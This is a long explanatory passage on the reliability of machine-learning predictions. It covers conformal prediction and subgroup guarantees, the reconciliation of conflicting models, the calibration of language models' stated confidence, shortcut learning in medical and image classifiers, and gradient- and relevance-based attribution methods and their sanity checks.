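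The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the only features are the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, the hospital can use only the past patients who gave identical answers. It can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Coverage for each input can then approach the target as the data grow, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would be feasible, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. One crude method is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. About five out of 1,000 patients would then get a wrong prediction, and even if all five belonged to the same subgroup of 100, that subgroup would still have 95% coverage. But this makes the predictions much wider. Barber and colleagues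 proved that, for predictions of a number such as a change in blood pressure, essentially no method can do better than this crude one if it has to work for every population. The guarantee is hard to meet because it applies to every subgroup of that size, including arbitrary collections of people who have nothing in common.

Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are much easier to get. Vovk calculates a separate $\hat{q}$ for each group, using only held-out cases from that group. In the hospital example, this would raise coverage for the rare form to 90%, but the sets for those patients would be larger. The hospital would also need a way to recognise the group before the diagnosis, and the group needs enough held-out cases. With only eight, the rule requires the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

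Vovk's groups cannot overlap, but patients belong to many groups at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that works for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones such as women, smokers and people over 65. One version keeps coverage in each group $G$ between $1 - \alpha$ and

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\Pr(X \in G)},$$

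where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups on the list. With five groups, 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has coverage between 90% and 95%. A second version, which uses some randomness, gives exactly 90%. These are much better guarantees than a single overall figure, but a smoker over 65 still gets an average over smokers and an average over people over 65, and neither need hold for older smokers unless they are on the list too.

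### Which group a person belongs to

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class in 1949. To find the probability of a single event, we have to place it in a class of similar events, and different classes give different probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of Alice, whose life insurer wants to know her chance of dying within a year. Suppose the death rate is 1% among women of her age, 3% among women of her age with high blood pressure, and 2% among those who also exercise regularly. Alice belongs to all three groups, and all three rates can be correct. Using everything the insurer knows about her would not help, because the group would shrink until it contained only Alice, and her outcome is not yet known.

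Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not a problem. The paper separates the practical problem of choosing a class from a metaphysical problem for theories on which every event has one true probability. Giving up the idea that Alice has one true probability avoids the metaphysical problem, but the insurer still has to set a price, and that price depends on the class chosen.

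### Reconciling two models

Equally accurate models may give Alice different probabilities, even though giving each person a probability seems to avoid choosing a class. Roth and colleagues argue that such conflicts can't be both widespread and impossible to fix, because the disagreements show where to look for errors.

Their procedure first finds everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than a margin $\epsilon$, then splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher probability. Within each group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one model's average must be off by more than $\epsilon/2$ from the actual rate in that group. If the group is large, fresh data will show which. The procedure then shifts that model's predictions for the whole group by its average error $\Delta$. This lowers the model's Brier score by $\mu\Delta^2$,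 where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. The process repeats until the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ for less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of people. It must end because every round lowers a Brier score, and no Brier score can fall below 0.

The amount of data needed grows roughly as $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of people still in dispute, so halving that share takes about eight times as much data. The amount does not depend on how complicated the models are.

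This is consistent with the conflicts that Marx and colleagues found, because they compared only linear classifiers and a reconciled model need not be linear. In their example of 100 points at the corners of a square, classifier A predicts positive and classifier B predicts negative for the 50 points at (1, 0) and (1, 1). If we treat these predictions as probabilities of 100% and 0%, each model is off by 50 percentage points on average, because half of the 50 points are positive. The procedure therefore moves both predictions to 50%. The models' Brier scores fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and they now agree about all 100 points.

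However, every point at (1, 0) is positive and every point at (1, 1) is negative, so the two models have agreed on 50% for cases that the features fully determine. Roth and colleagues state that their method guarantees that models agree, but not that they are right. Here a third model, such as the decision tree that gets all 100 points right, would disagree with the other two and lead to their correction. In other cases, the data could never show which probability is right. Roth and colleagues imagine a world where the chance of rain is 50% every day, and another where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so that each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. The weather records would look the same in both.

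The procedure also leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the models agree about 99% of people, each person in the other 1% still has two conflicting forecasts. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts, much as an ensemble that abstains leaves them to someone else, or using the forecast that favours the person. Both options are practical because there are few such cases, but they only produce a decision and don't reveal the person's probability.

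### The stated confidence of language models

Users can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, and it will usually give a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, and five models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

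The best scores are evidence that confidence can carry information about particular questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence was more informative than its average accuracy. Part of the gain may come from telling groups of questions apart, such as calculations and questions about a kiosk, rather than individual questions.

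Confidence can also be badly calibrated and still useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored. But the model's forecasts were some help in choosing a problem, with an AUROC of 0.71, while a constant forecast would have been none. It resolved 2 of the 42 conjectures that it rated at 50% to 59% and 3 of the 8 that it rated at 80% to 89%. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate, and a mathematician could not have told from the ratings which three of those eight conjectures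 the model would resolve.

On other tasks, researchers found that confidence was of little or no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one task, identifying an author by age. Three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to its average of 88 out of 100. Stated confidence was far more helpful for guessing which model had answered than whether the answer was right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise reports no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The models it tested were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer to the same question presented as the user's. Some wrong answers got a confidence near 0% as the user's and up to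 60% as the model's own.

In a test of models from six companies, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. That figure alone does not prove poor calibration, because a calibrated model can also make most of its errors at high confidence. If it gave 900 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, it would make 90 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so 64% of its errors would come at 90% confidence. The study's stronger evidence of poor calibration is that models often stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right much less often than that.

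Another approach is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that solved an algebra problem correctly. On seven rewordings with the same meaning, it gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. Across two sets of mathematics problems, this instability had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with difficulty, measured as the share of other models that failed the problem. The model's average uncertainty in choosing each next word or word fragment had a correlation of only about 0.25 with difficulty. Like the conflict ratio for classifiers, the rewording test works on a single case and needs no answer key. But it measures how stable the answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer to every version.

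## How correct predictions can rest on the wrong features

A classifier with a high test score can still handle some inputs badly, because it fails on a small subgroup or relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not a sound reason for it.

Suppose a model is right about 98% of 950 inputs and 40% of another 50. It gets 931 + 20 = 951 out of 1,000 right. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

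$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g a_g = 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.951,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of inputs in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the accuracy in that group. The small group has little weight, so its accuracy hardly affects the total. A score of 951 would even be possible with a single right answer among the 50, if the model were right about all the others.

A shortcut usually raises a model's test score. The training and test sets usually come from the same collection of data, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. The model fails only on inputs where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

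### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Developers can easily check a model's accuracy on a subgroup that their records identify, such as women or people over 65. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied subgroups that the labels don't identify. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and may need different treatment.

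One example is a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was 0.994. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the roughly 12 that the network missed.

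A more serious case concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist looked through the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Untreated cases are the dangerous ones, but 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so a model that only looked for drains would find all of those and miss every patient who still needed treatment.

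The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 shows that the overall figure was a poor guide to how well the model worked for the patients most at risk. It does not prove that the model used the drain, because treated and untreated cases may also differ in other visible ways. Removing the drain from the images and running the model again would have tested this more directly.

Reviewing errors by hand takes experts a lot of time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped the test images by the network's internal representations and compared the groups' error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person inspecting the groups could have spotted the pattern. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same search separated the known subgroups poorly.

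*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason such searches can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, so its internal representation may no longer contain the differences that define the subgroup. Breaking down results by recorded attributes can also fail because hospital records often omit details of how staff took the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

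### The horse classifier

Clever Hans, a horse who became famous around 1900 for seeming to count, was responding to the facial expressions of his questioners. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on unintended cues, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a model in a well-known image competition with 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image. By average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the photographs that contain an object above the rest, the two were about equally good at recognising horses, with 81.6%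 for the neural network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

The researchers then computed a heatmap for each of several single photographs, showing how much each part contributed to the prediction. In one photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag like this.

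The researchers checked the heatmaps by editing the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps alone because they show directly that the tag affects the older classifier's output.

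The tag can explain only some of the classifier's correct answers, since most of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the heatmaps of all the horse photographs by similarity. In some groups the classifier relied on the tag, in another on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. Only an explanation of a particular prediction shows which of these features led to the correct answer.

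The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for many years, although explaining one test image can be enough to reveal the problem.

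### Wolves, huskies and newsgroup posts

Another well-known example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The researchers who introduced LIME in 2016 deliberately made it a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise.

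The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that mattered most, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. The experiment also does not show how often classifiers pick up such shortcuts in ordinary use.

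The same researchers also studied a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. In a standard collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism, header lines and authors' names often reveal the topic. A classifier trained on the original posts reached 94.0% accuracy on the test set, and one trained after many of these clues were removed reached 88.6%. The researchers then tested both on web pages about the two subjects, which they had collected separately. The first classifier, which a developer would have chosen for its higher test accuracy, scored 57.3%, not much better than guessing, while the second scored 69.0%.

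### Hospitals as a clue to disease

A model trained on medical data can use the hospital the data came from as a shortcut. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. The network trained on data from both institutions had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

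Much of the 0.931 AUROC came from a difference in pneumonia rates between the two institutions. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. About nine-tenths of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four-fifths of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

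The researchers trained a neural network to identify which institution an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the source. On X-rays from a single institution, where knowing the source doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUROC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

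The lower score in Indiana might have had other causes, such as different labelling rules, and the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with five samples of 20,000 patients. In each sample, half the patients came from each institution and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The samples differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the institutions.

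| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same institutions | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and NIH, where its training data came from. As the gap between the rates grew, its scores rose on data from those two institutions and fell on data from Indiana. A developer who tested only on data from Mount Sinai and NIH would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

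Models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays showed an even more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published models had been trained on X-rays from two sources, one with only infected patients and the other with only uninfected patients. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers rebuilt such models using 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken from scientific articles and websites, and over 112,000 X-rays from one American institution. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that they built and audited hundreds of models to allow for chance variation in training.

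The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data, in which both groups of patients came from the same region, had a similar loss on the original data. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows drawn on it for journal articles. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, which changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps and swaps helped to explain why the models did worse on outside data.

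A test on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. The positions of infected and uninfected patients differed in a similar way in both data sets, and the models used this difference. Some of the performance the models kept on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A misleading feature can also reflect a real pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a simpler system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked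 very well. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they did not know what other such patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both readable and accurate. It calculates risk as a sum of separate terms,

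$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, each $f_j$ depends on one feature, and the $f_{ij}$ are a small number of terms for pairs of features. A doctor can plot each term as a curve or a heat map and see how much it adds to a patient's score. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

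The plot showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is also because these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. This approach suits data in which each feature has a meaning, such as age or asthma, but a doctor could learn very little from a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

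### Shortcuts in recent models

Newer and larger models also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark built to expose them in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It identifies and validates 124 misleading patterns, and reports that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with misleading patterns they had not seen before but reduced their overall performance, as one would expect if shortcuts help models answer ordinary questions correctly.

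In medicine, a vision-language model may answer a question about a scan from the question's wording alone. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the usual medical benchmarks therefore overstates how well models reason about images. One can check a single answer by replacing the scan with another that calls for a different answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably made little use of the scan.

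*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model biased by annotations on the images, and looks for the attention heads responsible, which are components that combine information from different parts of an image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) notes that this type of model also condenses the whole image into one summary, and may reach the right diagnosis even when that summary has little to do with the diseased area.

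A shortcut can enter a system before anyone trains a classifier. Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on general data, to their own task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanations of model outputs and found widespread reliance on the wrong features in models that learn from unlabelled data, as many foundation models do. One such fault could affect several diagnostic tools built on the same model.

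### Whether better validation is enough

Better testing revealed many of these faults, which suggests that developers should improve their tests and need not explain individual predictions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make this case for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, arguing that current explanation methods can mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on data from inside and outside the hospital instead, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. Oakden-Rayner was the radiologist who found the chest-drain subgroup, by reviewing errors without an explanation method.

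A philosophical defence of the same view starts from existing medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they were justified because experience showed that it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may mean more missed diagnoses.

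On this view, the asthma case shows that a model should be validated for its intended use. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but using it to decide who needs that care would have been a mistake. Caruana (2022) makes a similar distinction in slides, calling the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The main reply is that people can test for a shortcut only if they already suspect it. A test at a second hospital would not have exposed the asthma pattern if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, because the model would again have scored well by predicting that they would survive. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed it, but would have endangered the patients sent home. The researchers in the 1990s knew about the asthma pattern only because a rule-based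 system, whose rules they could read, had also learned it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk of death. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

A known shortcut can be simple to test for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each classify patients as infected or uninfected using one irrelevant property of their X-rays, such as sharpness or contrast. The models succeeded on COVIDx, a public data set from computer scientists, but not on three data sets that medical professionals had curated. A data set that passes these tests may still contain a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

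The reply is weaker against tests on data from elsewhere, because such tests can reveal a problem before anyone suspects its cause. Zech and colleagues could see the lower score in Indiana without a theory about metal markers. But such a test works only if the shortcut is missing or less helpful in the new data, and patient positioning in the COVID-19 study did not meet this condition.

Explanations also depend on someone noticing what is odd about them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand but missed the aeroplane padding, which they found only after grouping the heatmaps automatically. Using both approaches therefore makes sense, particularly where the test data from every hospital may contain the same shortcut.

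## Explaining a prediction by gradients and relevance passed back through the network

The heatmaps that led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the source tags on the horse photographs are feature attributions. They come from a family of methods that work backwards from a neural network's output to its input. These methods need the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but many are fast.

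A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, then adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a total $z$. In most image networks, the unit passes on $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Researchers call this function a ReLU and write it as $\max(0, z)$.

### The gradient

Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the model's probability $p$ at the input in question:

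$$\eta(x) = \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the probability would change if one feature rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Suppose the gradient for a lender's model has an entry of 0.01 for an applicant's income and −0.03 for her debts, both in thousands of dollars. Another $1,000 of income would raise her predicted chance of repaying by about one percentage point, and another $1,000 of debt would lower it by about three. For a photograph, the gradient has an entry for every pixel, and developers can display the entries as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

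The gradient shows which small changes would move the output now. It does not show how the output got to its present level. Take a very small network with one feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because a small change in either direction has no effect, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this problem saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function as its example and reports that saturation also makes gradients highlight irrelevant parts of real photographs.

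Baehrens and colleagues had noticed a related problem with support vector machines, a type of classifier. Far from the training data, the classifier's raw score falls towards zero and the gradient of that score can point in the wrong direction. This is partly why they took gradients from a smoother model that imitated the classifier.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by adding up gradients over a whole path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and runs in a straight line to the input $x$. A point on it is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, each feature $i$ changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, so it changes the output at the rate $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change in the output:

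$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The term for feature $i$ is its integrated gradient. The equation also proves that the method satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the path passes through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

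In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. Developers can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that identifies what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that the model treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although their neighbours differed, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

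Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller feature, so it gets all the credit. A method that changes one feature at a time and averages over both orders gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers is somewhat subjective.

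### How the baseline changes the answer

An integrated gradient explains the difference between the input and the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the explanation of the same prediction. In the first example, $x$ gets an attribution of 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.

The sign of a feature's contribution can also change with the comparison. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Her income contributes +80 points compared with someone who has no income, but −20 compared with an average applicant who earns $50,000. Both figures are correct, but a refused applicant probably wants to know how she compares with people who got the loan.

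For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline. They advise developers to check that the baseline has a score near zero and contains no signal, and mention that random noise would also meet the second condition. Under the formula, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts.

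### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit shares its score, or relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the value that unit $i$ passed on, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to the biases. The scores that reach the pixels make up the heatmap.

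The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 5 and −4.9, they add up to only 0.1, and a relevance of 3 turns into scores of 150 and −147. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 changes the scores to 75 and −73.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of 3. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. A stricter version counts only positive connections and would pass back 3 and 0. Different rules can therefore produce very different explanations from the same network.

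In ReLU networks the basic rule gives much the same result as multiplying each feature by its gradient, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, so it has an implicit baseline of zero. It also fails on the saturated example, because at $x = 2$ the network's only ReLU outputs zero, so the bias gets all the relevance and $x$ gets none. DeepLIFT, a later variant, avoids this by comparing each unit's value with its value for a chosen reference input.

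Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a serious fault if the explanation is meant to describe how the output depends on the input, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to know how one network does its calculation. LRP also used to need separate rules for each type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that avoids this by working on the record of operations that standard software already keeps.

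Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of coarse maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $S$ over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

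The result, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is a blurry patch over the region that most supported the class. It shows roughly where the evidence was, but not which details affected the prediction.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

A method could produce a heatmap that convincingly outlines the object from the photograph alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained another network to memorise them with more than 95% accuracy. This network could do no better than chance on new images, so maps that explain what a network has learned should look different for this network than for one trained on the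 correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no training data. Such a map over a scan would show a doctor where the edges are, but very little about the diagnosis.

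With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which contains the bird. But the signs of the scores changed, which a viewer looking only at the map's brightness would miss. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same after randomising only the last layer.

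Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the test to rank methods. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly on the test, but their arguments can be checked independently. One argument is that low similarity between the two maps counts as success, so a method that draws a new random picture each time gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

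Another argument is that randomising some layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whether the later layers' weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

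The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on these pictures.

These replies show that a larger change does not mean a better method. They defend guided backpropagation less well in the original experiments, where its maps stayed the same even after the researchers had randomised every layer, leaving no trained early layers to explain the similarity. The test is therefore useful for finding methods whose maps do not depend on the weights on a given task, but not for choosing among the methods that pass.

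### Changing the map and keeping the prediction

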